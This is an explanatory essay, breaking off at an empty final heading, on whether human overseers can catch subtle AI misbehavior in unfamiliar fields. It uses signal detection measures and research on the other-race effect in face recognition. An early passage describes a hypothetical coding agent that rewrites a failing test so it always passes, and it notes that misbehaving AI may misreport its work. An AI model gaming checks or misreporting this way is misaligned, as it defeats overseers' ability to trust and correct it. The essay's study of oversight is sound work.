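# Can human overseers spot subtle AI misbehavior in unfamiliar domains?

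## What a reviewer has to detect, and how detection is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people examine what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it where necessary. Hospitals, software companies and public agencies rely on it as a safeguard, in some cases because the law requires it. Reviewers often know the material only slightly. For example, a programmer may review code in a language she seldom writes, or a content moderator may judge a joke from another country. Psychologists have long studied a seemingly similar difficulty, the other-race effect, in which people are worse at recognizing and matching faces from other racial groups than faces from their own. Researchers have not settled how similar the two difficulties are, or whether what helps with one helps with the other.

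A medical case shows what such a reviewer has to detect. In May 2024 Google researchers published a paper introducing Med-Gemini, a set of AI models that can summarize health data and write radiology reports. In one brain scan the AI identified an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", which Futurism quoted in *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia*. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain, and the basilar artery carries blood to the brainstem, but there are no basilar ganglia. According to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database, nobody at Google caught the phrase in the paper or the blog post announcing it. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, spotted it more than a year after publication. Google then edited the blog post without publicly acknowledging the change, left the paper as it was, and called the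 phrase a simple misspelling of "basal ganglia".

Google's explanation may be right, and many neurologists would guess what the report meant. But a doctor who thought the phrase referred to the basilar artery would worry about a different and more dangerous problem. *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper* (OECD, 2025) lists misdiagnosis and inappropriate treatment among the possible results. A reader who has never studied the brain has almost no way to spot the error, because both words are real anatomical terms, the grammar is correct, and the sentence has the usual clipped style of a radiology report.

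### Misbehavior, error and failure

A reviewer, or overseer, is a person who examines an AI system's outputs or actions and decides whether to accept, correct or stop them. Misbehavior is subtle when the system departs from what people asked or permitted it to do, but its output still looks normal on the surface.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. If the agent rewrites the test so that it always passes, that is subtle misbehavior, because the code is tidy and the agent truthfully reports in its summary that all tests pass. If the agent tries to fix the program but misreads a date format, that is an honest error. If it stops halfway with an error message, the failure is visible. The available evidence suggests that the Med-Gemini phrase was an honest error, like the misread date.

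One review has to catch all of these, because the reviewer sees the output but usually not how it was produced. In a four-hundred-line change, the altered test and the misread date may look equally harmless, and either can ruin a customer's invoices. Researchers on oversight define the job just as broadly. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues include errors, malfunctions and inadequate outputs in what overseers should detect. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add malicious manipulation and judgments about justice and fairness. An unfamiliar subject can also make a visible failure subtle, as when garbled Japanese looks like Japanese to someone who cannot read it.

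An AI that misbehaves may also give a false account of its work, whereas an honest error comes with no attempt to hide it. A reviewer's success at catching planted mistakes therefore does not necessarily predict success at catching misbehavior.

Two kinds of skill could help a reviewer. Domain expertise is knowledge of and practice in the subject of an output, such as knowing which structures a brain contains. Perceptual expertise is the learned ability to quickly tell apart similar members of one category, such as birds, faces or X-rays. A radiologist normally has both, but a medical student can know exactly what a tumor is and still fail to see one on a scan. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say an overseer needs "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognize a risk and know what would reduce it. For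 some risks, this includes social or cultural knowledge. They also require the power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions, but these don't help an overseer who cannot tell that anything is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures, and organizations can choose which to draw on.

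### Signal detection

Comparing two reviewers requires scoring their judgments of sound items as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, provides a way to do this.

Flagging a faulty output is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm. Passing a sound output is a correct rejection, an awkward name here because the reviewer accepts the output and rejects only the suggestion that something is wrong with it. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

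The theory assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but the amount varies, so a sound output sometimes looks odd and a faulty one sometimes looks fine. In the simplest version both sets of values form bell curves of equal width, and the curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

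d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

The criterion is how much evidence a reviewer wants before saying that something is wrong. Its usual measure is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

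A value of zero puts the line midway between the peaks. A reviewer with a positive value is slow to raise an alarm, and one with a negative value is quick to raise it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a single accuracy score mixes the two measures, so accuracy can change because reviewers discriminate better or only because they reject more readily.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a face-recognition example to show why separating d′ from the criterion matters. Two people study 25 faces and then judge 50, half of them new. The first person calls 84% of the studied faces old and 16% of the new ones old. The second calls 98% of the studied faces old and 50% of the new ones old. The first person is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. They differ only in the criterion, which is 0 for the first person and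 −1 for the second, who needs less evidence to call a face old.

Measuring a real reviewer this way requires a test with both faulty and sound items, and the tester must know which are which. In ordinary work nobody knows how many faults slipped through, so testers plant known faults, called seeded errors, among real items. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such testing with a checklist that records whether overseers have had training and have a stop button. The checklist is easier to carry out, but a reviewer who detects nothing can pass it. In a small test, a reviewer might catch all five seeded errors, which gives a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for checking AI-assisted work, adds half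 a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

### What moves each measure

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to AI oversight. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory is easy to apply to inaccuracy, but applying it to unfairness first requires choosing a standard, since an alarm that counts as a hit under one definition of fairness may be a false alarm under another. Misbehavior raises the same difficulty. Unless the instructions settle whether an agent may edit the tests, nobody can score a reviewer's objection to such an edit as a hit or a false alarm.

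Langer and colleagues sort the influences on sensitivity and on the criterion into features of the task, the system and the person. Gaube and colleagues, including Langer, later described in more detail how these influences work. In their framework, poor interfaces, too little viewing time, waning attention or motivation, and gaps in training stop an overseer from noticing cues. Prior beliefs, experience, and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect how the overseer interprets a cue after noticing it. Roughly, trouble noticing cues should lower sensitivity and beliefs about downsides should shift the criterion, while experience could plausibly affect both.

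An experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) supports part of that division. It gave 290 people sets of 16 words, with misleading words mixed in, and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants worked alone, others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The recommendations did lower the criterion, c, by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone, which means that participants needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Participants with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no significant difference to the criterion. These were lay people solving word puzzles, so their knowledge fell well short of professional expertise, and they were detecting themes rather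 than AI faults. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect knowledge of a subject to correct a misplaced criterion.

Changes in the criterion can easily look like changes in skill. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from Texas McCombs, describes a study in which people read short biographies along with an AI system's recommendations. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanations highlighted words related to gender than when they highlighted words relevant to the task. The extra overrides were no more accurate, so participants had become more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. A drop in corrections is equally ambiguous. *AI blind spot*, from Monash Business School, reported that more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. They may have looked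 less closely, or they may have seen the unfairness just as well but wanted more evidence before overruling a machine. Knowing how often they changed fair grades would help distinguish these explanations.

Chen and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested AI overseers instead of people. As the accounts accompanying another model's recommendations grew more detailed, the overseers kept rejecting over 99% of the faulty recommendations. But the share of correct recommendations that the most suspicious overseer rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Counting only the faults caught would have made this overseer look nearly perfect.

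### A worked example

If 20 of 1,000 AI outputs are faulty, the prevalence, or share of reviewed items that are faulty, is 2%. A specialist in the subject who flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones catches 16 faults and raises 98 false alarms, so 16 of the 114 flags are correct (14%). A newcomer who flags 60% of the faulty outputs and 20% of the sound ones catches 12 faults and raises 196 false alarms, so 12 of the 208 flags are correct (about 6%). The table also shows what would happen if each reviewer kept the same sensitivity and changed only the criterion.

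| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Faults caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Newcomer | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 12 | 196 | 6% |
| Specialist, slower to flag | 60% | 3.1% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 12 | 30 | 29% |
| Newcomer, quicker to flag | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 | 16 | 392 | 4% |

The specialist and the newcomer have almost the same criterion, so nearly all of the difference between them is sensitivity. The newcomer can match the specialist's 16 catches by becoming more suspicious, but would then raise 392 false alarms. A specialist who is more reluctant to flag outputs catches only 12, as many as the newcomer, because of a stricter criterion rather than lower sensitivity. Percent correct would be a poor measure of these differences, because a person who approved everything unread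 would be right about 980 outputs, compared with 898 for the specialist and about 796 for the newcomer.

Prevalence strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be right, although it does not enter the formula for d′. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty and the rates stayed the same, 67% of the specialist's alarms would be right, compared with 43% of the newcomer's. As AI systems improve, faults become rarer, so a reviewer of constant skill raises a growing proportion of false alarms. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right 90% of the time, overseen by doctors who are right 80% of the time. Suppose the diagnoses are yes-or-no and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. In 100 cases, a doctor who overrides the tool at every disagreement corrects 8 of its 10 mistakes but replaces 18 of its 90 right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy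 falls from 90% to 80%.

Where the criterion should lie depends on prevalence and on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard rule for the highest expected value. A reviewer should raise an alarm when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

β* = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

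At 2% prevalence the first ratio is 49. If the stakes on both sides are equal, a reviewer should flag an output only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely with a fault as without one. A specialist who followed this rule would catch about 4 of the 20 faults, with 2 false alarms. The newcomer would catch practically none, because at a d′ of 1.1 hardly any output looks that suspicious. If a fault matters 49 times as much as a needless alarm, β* drops to 1 and the best criterion for both reviewers is the midpoint. So a reviewer who approves everything in an unfamiliar field isn't necessarily lazy or gullible. Low sensitivity can itself be a reason for a high criterion, which makes sensitivity and criterion harder to separate in practice than in theory.

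Calibration is a separate measure of how closely a reviewer's confidence matches how often the reviewer is right. If the newcomer feels 50% sure of each alarm and 6% of them are right, the newcomer is badly calibrated, whatever the value of d′. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes scoring people who judge debates between AIs on their confidence as well as on d′. Confidence matters in review because people rely on it to decide when to ask for help, and a reviewer who does not know the subject may not know when to ask.

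The newcomer's figures were assumed, so they don't show whether unfamiliarity with a subject lowers a real reviewer's sensitivity, shifts the criterion or does both, or whether either effect can be reversed. An employer might correct a misplaced criterion with new instructions or a clearer statement of the harm a miss can do, but lost sensitivity would call for teaching, better tools or a different reviewer. Face research is a good source of evidence because its experiments routinely test both familiar and unfamiliar groups of faces and record false alarms as well as hits.

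## The other-race effect: what is lost and what is not

Most experiments on the other-race effect use an old/new recognition task, like the earlier example in which people study 25 faces and then judge 50. Here, some faces are of the participant's own race and some are of another. Calling a studied face old is a hit, and calling a new face old is a false alarm. Researchers use the rates of each to calculate d′ and criterion separately for own-race and other-race faces.

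### How large the effect is

*Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) pooled 39 articles on such experiments, with 91 separate samples and nearly 5,000 participants. The median study showed each face for three seconds and tested people two minutes later. People had 1.4 times the odds of correctly recognizing a studied face if it was an own-race face, and 1.56 times the odds of wrongly claiming to have seen a new face if it was an other-race face.

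Suppose a woman studies 40 faces of her own race and 40 of another, then sees them mixed with 40 new faces of each race. She recognizes 28 of the 40 own-race faces she studied (70%) and mistakes 8 of the new ones for old (20%). Her odds of a hit are 28 to 12, or 2.33. Dividing by 1.4 gives odds of 1.67 for other-race faces, a hit rate of 62.5%, or 25 faces. Her odds of a false alarm are 8 to 32, or 0.25, and multiplying by 1.56 gives 0.39, a rate of 28%, or about 11 faces. With other-race faces, she therefore misses three more of the faces she studied and mistakes about three more new faces for old. Her d′ falls from about 1.4 to 0.9, which is clearly worse but still far better than chance. The starting rates of 70% and 20% are assumptions, but the example gives an idea of the scale.

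Meta-analyses usually report a standardized difference instead of odds:

g = (own-race average − other-race average) / standard deviation

The absolute value of g was 0.24 for hits, 0.39 for false alarms and 0.82 for sensitivity. Because g measures a difference in standard deviations of people's scores, the last figure means that d′ fell by 0.82 standard deviations, not by 0.82 units. The woman's drop of about 0.47 in d′ would give a g of 0.82 if the standard deviation of d′ scores were about 0.57.

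The criterion also shifted, but less (g = 0.30). Participants needed less evidence before calling an other-race face familiar. Meissner and Brigham doubt that people apply a looser standard to these faces. In the memory model they favor, a person's threshold for saying "old" stays the same, but new other-race faces feel more familiar than new own-race faces because the person has stored fewer of the details that distinguish one from another. More of them therefore cross the threshold. The criterion measure, c, is calculated relative to the midpoint between the familiarity of old and new faces, so it changes when new faces feel more familiar, even if the threshold doesn't.

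The direction of this shift doesn't transfer directly to AI review, because people say "old" to report that a face is familiar, while reviewers raise an alarm to report that something is wrong. If an output in an unfamiliar field feels much like others the reviewer has seen, the reviewer is more likely to let it through than to flag it.

In court, false alarms are the more worrying half of the effect. Meissner and Brigham describe a 1971 case in which Florida prosecutors charged five Black men with a murder committed during a robbery. No forensic evidence linked them to the scene, but five white eyewitnesses identified them, and courts convicted two of the men, partly on confessions that investigators had coerced. Investigators for the defense later found the three real culprits. The court had excluded a psychologist's testimony about mistaken identifications across races, partly because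 so few studies existed.

*Three-level meta-analysis of the other-race bias in facial identification* (Lee and Penrod, 2022) pooled 159 journal articles published between 1969 and 2021. These contained 747 effect sizes from 24,937 participants, according to *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, by Töredi, Mansour and colleagues. As in 2001, other-race faces produced fewer hits, more false alarms, lower sensitivity and a laxer criterion. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, did not undermine these findings. Töredi and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to the earlier estimate.

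The effect varies around that average. In the 2001 analysis, the loss of sensitivity was larger for white participants (g = 1.06) than for Black participants (0.66), mainly because white participants made many more false alarms to other-race faces. Lee and Penrod also found a difference between white and non-white participants. A smaller meta-analysis, *How is race perceived during adolescence*, found an effect of only 0.24 in people aged about 10 to 22. Some other-race faces are also harder than others. In *Differences in Looking at Own- and Other-Race Faces Are Subtle and Analysis-Dependent*, 30 white observers did about as well with African faces as with white ones, but had more trouble with Chinese faces.

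Across the studies that Meissner and Brigham pooled, the loss of sensitivity was also greater when participants had less time to study each face. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only viewing time. Still, it fits the idea that people can partly make up for unfamiliarity by looking longer, which a reviewer with a long queue may not have time to do.

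### Matching faces that stay in view

An old/new task tests perception and memory together, but a reviewer can usually see the output throughout the review. If people saw other-race faces perfectly well and only forgot them sooner, the effect would have little relevance to reviewing.

Matching tasks remove most of the need for memory. In the simplest version, two photographs stay in view while the participant decides whether they show the same person. In another, the participant looks for a target face in an array displayed beside it. Megreya, White and Burton (2011) gave British and Egyptian viewers a matching task in *The other-race effect does not rely on memory*. The viewers were worse at matching other-race faces than own-race faces, even though the faces stayed on screen. Some of the difficulty must therefore arise while people are looking at the faces.

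This makes the effect more relevant to review, though some reviews resemble matching more closely than others. Someone checking a translation against the original can see both texts. Someone judging a radiology report without the scan can still see the report, but has to compare it with a remembered idea of what such reports should contain, which takes memory as well as perception.

Results are also less consistent for matching faces than for remembering them. *Investigating the other race effect* (2023) notes a weakness in several studies, which tested participants of only one race. If white participants do worse with East Asian faces, the East Asian pairs may simply have been harder. Testing both groups on both sets solves this problem, because a harder set should lower both groups' scores.

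The experiment in that article tested 100 white and 95 Black participants in the UK. Each judged 40 pairs of photographs of foreign celebrities on a seven-point scale from "definitely not the same person" to "definitely the same person". The score was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5. White participants showed no sign of the other-race effect, averaging 0.81 for both races of face. Black participants did show it, averaging 0.87 for Black faces and 0.83 for white faces. Under the bell-curve model, that difference is roughly 0.25 in d′, about half the loss in the memory example.

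Megreya and colleagues found that viewers who matched own-race faces well also tended to match other-race faces well. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, report the same high correlation in two different tasks. The size of a person's own-race advantage, by contrast, is not very stable. In a study of 129 people that Meissner and Brigham cite, scores from two sessions correlated at 0.56 for own-race faces and 0.44 for other-race faces, but at only 0.21 for the difference between them. Some of this instability is expected, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. Even so, a person's general skill with faces seems to predict their performance on unfamiliar faces better than any single measurement of their own-race advantage.

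In one task, Wang and colleagues asked participants to sort many photographs into piles, one for each person. With other-race faces, participants made more errors and more piles. Making too many piles means splitting one person into several, which is not what one would expect if other-race faces simply all looked alike. Unfamiliarity can hide a difference between two people, but it can also make one person look like two when the lighting or expression changes. A reviewer could plausibly make both kinds of mistake. In an unfamiliar programming language, for instance, a reviewer might overlook a changed operator that alters the result and object to a harmless difference between two spellings of the same command.

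### Eyes, hair and average faces

In *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020) investigated which parts of a face the loss affects. They worked in Malaysia, where about half the population is Malay, 24% Chinese and 7% Indian. Their first experiment tested 71 Malaysian students from these three groups and 23 British exchange students. The researchers cropped every photograph to an oval that showed the eyes, nose and mouth but not the hair or ears.

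Participants studied 32 faces for five seconds each, then spent three minutes on a questionnaire. They then saw 16 of the studied faces mixed with 16 new ones. Each studied person smiled in one photograph and had a neutral expression in the other, so participants could not succeed by remembering a particular picture. Malaysian Chinese participants had a lower d′ for Malay and white faces than for Chinese faces. Malay participants did worse with Chinese and white faces than with Malay ones, and the British students did worse with Chinese and Malay faces than with white ones. Indian participants had a significant deficit only for Chinese faces. Growing up in a multiracial country had evidently not eliminated the effect.

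The 32 test faces covered four races, so each participant's d′ for a given race rested on about eight judgments. Group averages are much more reliable than any one person's score. The Indian faces were also more distinctive than the others, which makes comparisons involving them hard to interpret.

In the second experiment, 91 other students did the same task with the same photographs, but saw the whole head, including the hairline and the contour of the face. The own-race advantage was no longer statistically significant. Wong and colleagues compared the two experiments and found that the added features improved recognition of many other-race faces but did not significantly improve recognition of own-race faces in any group. Chinese participants, for example, recognized Malay and white faces better, and white participants recognized Chinese and Malay faces better.

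Participants may thus have recognized own-race faces by their eyes, noses and mouths, and relied more on hair and outline for other-race faces. The researchers warn that hairstyles may have masked the effect, since a participant can remember someone's hair without learning their face. Other studies have found an other-race effect with hair visible, including one in which Malaysian Chinese adults recognized African faces less well. Hair also stops being a useful cue when someone changes it. In reviewing AI output, the nearest equivalent would be layout, tone or a tidy summary, which can help a newcomer tell outputs apart but look normal when the misbehavior is subtle.

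More recent work has tried to show what an other-race face looks like to the person seeing it. The University of Toronto's *Brain activity, AI reveal why people struggle to recognize faces from other racial groups* (2025) describes two studies by Moaz Shoura, Adrian Nestor and their colleagues. In one, East Asian and white participants rated how similar faces were to each other. If someone rates face A as very like B and quite unlike C, then A must lie near B and far from C in that person's mental arrangement of faces. The researchers used the ratings and a generative adversarial network, a type of AI that produces lifelike images, to generate a picture of each face as the participant appeared to perceive it. They could then compare the picture with the original photograph.

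The reconstructions were more accurate for own-race faces, while those of other-race faces looked more average. One would expect this if participants gave many other-race faces similar ratings, because the ratings would then contain little to distinguish one face from another. The reconstructions are only estimates of a mental image, and they depend on the image generator as well as on the participant.

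The second study used electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, instead of ratings. The researchers reconstructed faces from the signals in the first 600 milliseconds after each one appeared. The signals differed less among other-race faces than among own-race faces, so some of the loss occurs within that time. The reconstructed other-race faces also looked younger and more expressive than the real ones. Random blur would not consistently make faces look younger, so unfamiliarity seems to cause some systematic distortion as well as a loss of detail.

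### Faster at seeing the category

People do better with other-race faces in some tasks. They tend to be faster at sorting other-race faces by race than own-race faces when asked to sort as quickly as possible. Meissner and Brigham describe a 1996 study by the psychologist Daniel Levin in which participants with a large own-race advantage in memory also had a large other-race advantage in sorting. Levin suggested that people register the race of an other-race face first and largely ignore the details that would identify the individual.

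Levin found a similar asymmetry in visual search, where a participant has to find the one face on the screen that differs in race from the others. In his experiments, published in 1996 and 2000, people found an other-race face among own-race faces faster than an own-race face among other-race faces. The same people who have trouble telling two other-race faces apart can thus be quicker to notice an other-race face than an own-race one. Poor eyesight or lack of effort could not easily explain both results.

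The reversal is less well established than the memory effect. Prunty, Jenkins and colleagues (2022), in *Ingroup and outgroup differences in face detection*, note that later search experiments have had inconsistent results. The sorting advantage can also be hard to interpret from a single experiment. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *The role of task demands in racial face encoding*, tested 27 Chinese participants. They took 779 milliseconds on average to classify a white face and 821 to classify an Asian one. But they also responded slightly faster to white faces in a memory task, and the advantage was not significantly larger in sorting. Their memory was no better for Asian faces (74% correct) than for white ones (75%). Because the study had no white participants for comparison, it can't rule out that the white photographs were easier to process.

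The experiments suggest that unfamiliarity mainly makes it harder to tell members of a category apart and leaves recognition of the category intact. A newcomer to medicine can see that a text is a radiology report and would notice if it broke off in the middle or turned into a recipe. "Basilar ganglia" does not stand out in this way, because the error is in a detail that separates a sound report from an unsound one. Subtle misbehavior is just as hard to spot for someone who recognizes only the category. If reviewing works like face perception, the fact that a reviewer easily recognizes a type of document is no evidence that they can find what is wrong with it.

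Even detection may be slightly worse for other-race faces. Prunty and colleagues argue that searching for a face of one race among faces of another tests whether people notice race, so they tested whether people notice that a face is present. They showed 288 cluttered scenes, such as shops and offices, to 57 Black South Africans and 58 white Britons. Half the scenes contained a computer-generated face, which could be Black, white or Asian. Participants detected 95.3% of faces from their own group, taking 848 milliseconds, and 93.7% of faces from the other participants' group, taking 868 milliseconds. Results for Asian faces, which were unfamiliar to both groups, were similar to those for the other group's faces, at 93.3% and 879 milliseconds. The own-group advantage remained when the researchers removed the faces' natural color. It was statistically reliable, but at 1.6 percentage points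 it was far smaller than the 7.5-point drop in hits in the memory example.

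## Why unfamiliar things look alike: perception, attention and motivation

Psychologists explain the other-race effect in two main ways. On the perceptual account, people lack the skill to tell other-race faces apart because they have had little practice. On the social-cognitive account, they could tell the faces apart but don't look closely, because once they have placed the person in a group they see no reason to. The difference matters for managing reviewers, because a reminder to be careful might correct inattention but is unlikely to supply a missing skill.

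### Face space

In 1991 the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed that people store faces as points in a mental "face space". Each dimension is a feature that varies between faces, and the distance between two points reflects how different the faces look. The theory doesn't specify the features, because people learn which ones help them tell apart the faces around them. *Those Virtual People all Look the Same to me* explains that features that separate own-race faces well may separate other-race faces badly, so several other-race faces can have the same values and lie close together in the space.

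Suppose a man has learned to tell people apart by eye spacing and mouth width, each scored from 0 to 10. Chins hardly vary where he grew up, so he ignores them. He has met four women, two from his own group and two from another.

| Woman | Group | Eye spacing | Mouth width | Chin length (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Own | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Beth | Own | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Cleo | Other | 9 | 8 | 2 |
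| Dina | Other | 9.6 | 8.8 | 6 |

The distance between two faces in his face space is

distance = √[(difference in eye spacing)² + (difference in mouth width)²]

Ana and Beth are √(3² + 4²) = 5 units apart, and Cleo and Dina are √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 unit apart. If his impression of a face varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, each distance is also his d′ for telling that pair apart. With an unbiased criterion, he correctly tells Ana from Beth more than 99% of the time, but Cleo from Dina only 69% of the time.

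The same arrangement produces false alarms. A new woman from the other group, at 9.3 and 8.4, is half a unit from both Cleo and Dina, so he will probably think he has met her. A new woman from his own group, at 5 and 3, is three units from Ana and even further from Beth.

Crowding is compatible with the finding that people sort photographs of other-race faces into too many piles, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose Cleo smiles and her mouth width rises to 9.5. Her smiling photograph is then 1.5 units from her neutral one and only 0.9 from Dina's neutral one. The man may therefore take the two pictures of Cleo for different women, and also take the smiling Cleo for Dina. Both mistakes become much less likely if he starts using chin length, which puts Cleo and Dina about 4 units apart and doesn't change the distance between the two pictures of Cleo.

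*Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* (Shoura, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the brain-recording study from Toronto, provides some direct evidence of crowding. The researchers showed 30 East Asian and 30 white faces to 20 East Asian and 20 white participants. They then used a computer program to predict from the brain signals which of two faces a participant had seen, and treated pairs that the program confused as close together. Own-race faces were further apart than other-race faces in both groups, but only by 2.78% in one and 1.44% in the other. Scalp recordings are noisy, so these percentages are a poor guide to the size of the difference in perception.

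Face space can also explain why people are often quick to sort other-race faces by race, as *Rapid saccadic categorization of other-race faces* notes. In the example, Cleo and Dina are close to each other and far from Ana and Beth, so a rough look is enough to place them in the other group, regardless of the man's interest in them.

### Stopping at the category

*The Categorization-Individuation Model* (Hugenberg, Young and colleagues, 2010) presents the strongest version of the social-cognitive account. Individuation means processing an item as a particular member of its category, rather than only sorting it into the category. In the model, an observer who notices a sign of group membership, such as skin tone, then attends to features that members of the group share, which are useless for telling them apart. A reason to care who the person is can redirect the observer's attention to features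 that differ between members.

In the model, everyday contact with members of a group also builds skill at telling them apart, but the observer has to be motivated to use it. On this view, a person with many friends of another race may still confuse strangers of that race when there is no reason to tell them apart. The model is therefore harder to refute than the simple claim that people ignore other groups.

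Some of the best evidence for it comes from experiments in which the groups don't differ by race. Bernstein, Young and Hugenberg (2007), in *The cross-category effect*, told students that some faces belonged to people at their own university and others to people at another one. The students recognized the supposed members of their own university better, although they had equal perceptual expertise with both sets of faces. The same happened with arbitrary groups the experimenters had created. Evidently, a label can affect how well people remember faces they can tell apart.

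It is less clear that a label can improve memory for other-race faces. *On the Other Side of the Fence* (Kloth, Shields and Rhodes, 2014) describes a study by Shriver and colleagues in which white students remembered white faces less well when those faces were labeled as from a rival university. Black faces labeled as from the students' own university were no easier to remember than other Black faces. Hehman and colleagues then found an improvement when they showed eight faces at a time and grouped them by university, which made race less prominent. The other-race effect disappeared, and it returned when they grouped the faces by race.

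Kloth and colleagues tried this layout with 40 Asian and 40 European Australian students, showing each screen of eight faces for 16 seconds. Average d′ was 0.68 for own-race faces and 0.52 for other-race faces, and neither the university labels nor the layout made a significant difference. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at own-race faces and also more at faces from their own university, but they remembered the own-university faces no better. The faces and participants differed from those in Hehman's study, so this was not an exact replication, but it weakens the main evidence that changing a label can bring other-race memory up to the own-race level.

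### Telling people to try harder

If people can individuate other-race faces but normally don't bother, simply telling them to pay more attention to these faces should improve their memory for them and shrink the gap with own-race faces. Under the categorization-individuation model, people who have had more contact with the other race should benefit most from this instruction.

Effort can also help somewhat under the perceptual account. In the face-space example, trying harder might mean looking at each woman four times instead of once. Averaging four independent looks halves the random variation, which raises d′ for Cleo and Dina from 1 to 2 and accuracy from 69% to 84%. But four looks at Ana and Beth would also double their d′, so the own-group advantage would remain. Using chin length would raise d′ for Cleo and Dina above 4 with a single look.

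In 2007 Hugenberg, Miller and Claypool told participants about the other-race effect before they studied the faces, and asked them to "try especially hard" with faces of another race. They showed a smaller effect than people who weren't given these instructions, because they recognized other-race faces better. The result was influential, partly because it suggested such an easy remedy.

The 2007 finding that individuation instructions reduce the cross-race effect has not held up well. Cruz, Palma and colleagues (2023), in *Do individuation instructions reduce the cross-race effect?*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Portugal, and registered their plans in advance. White participants studied 20 Black and 20 white faces, and half of the participants first received the 2007 instructions. They all then judged 80 faces, half of them new. *Pre-registered Research Grant Report by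 Tomás A. Palma* (2023) says the team analyzed data from 310 people in the United States and 293 in Portugal. In both countries, participants remembered own-race faces better, and the instructions did not reduce the difference. People who reported more contact with Black people did not benefit more from the instructions, which counts against the model's more specific prediction that they would.

The analysis of the American experiment left out about 40% of the original 520 participants. The Portuguese analysis left out a smaller share, 68 of 361, and gave the same result, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain it. Palma counts only two successes among ten earlier attempts to repeat the 2007 finding.

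A smaller experiment suggests why the results are mixed. Tüttenberg and Wiese (2020), in *Recognising other-race faces is more effortful*, gave the instructions to 18 white participants and ordinary directions to another 18, then tested both groups on white and East Asian faces. The own-race advantage in d′ was 0.66 without the instructions and 0.47 with them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Participants correctly recognized a smaller share of the East Asian faces they had studied than of the white ones, by 9.7 percentage points without the instructions and 2.4 points with them.

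The instructions had no detectable effect on false alarms. Across both groups, participants mistook about 30% of new East Asian faces for old ones, compared with 19% of new white faces. A greater readiness to say "old" could explain why hits rose but false alarms did not fall, although the criterion did not differ significantly between the groups. Tüttenberg and Wiese also recorded brain activity while participants studied the faces. The instructions enlarged the difference between the signals for East Asian faces that participants later remembered and those they later forgot, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater effort. If they are right, the extra effort improved recognition only modestly.

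### Whether people were already trying

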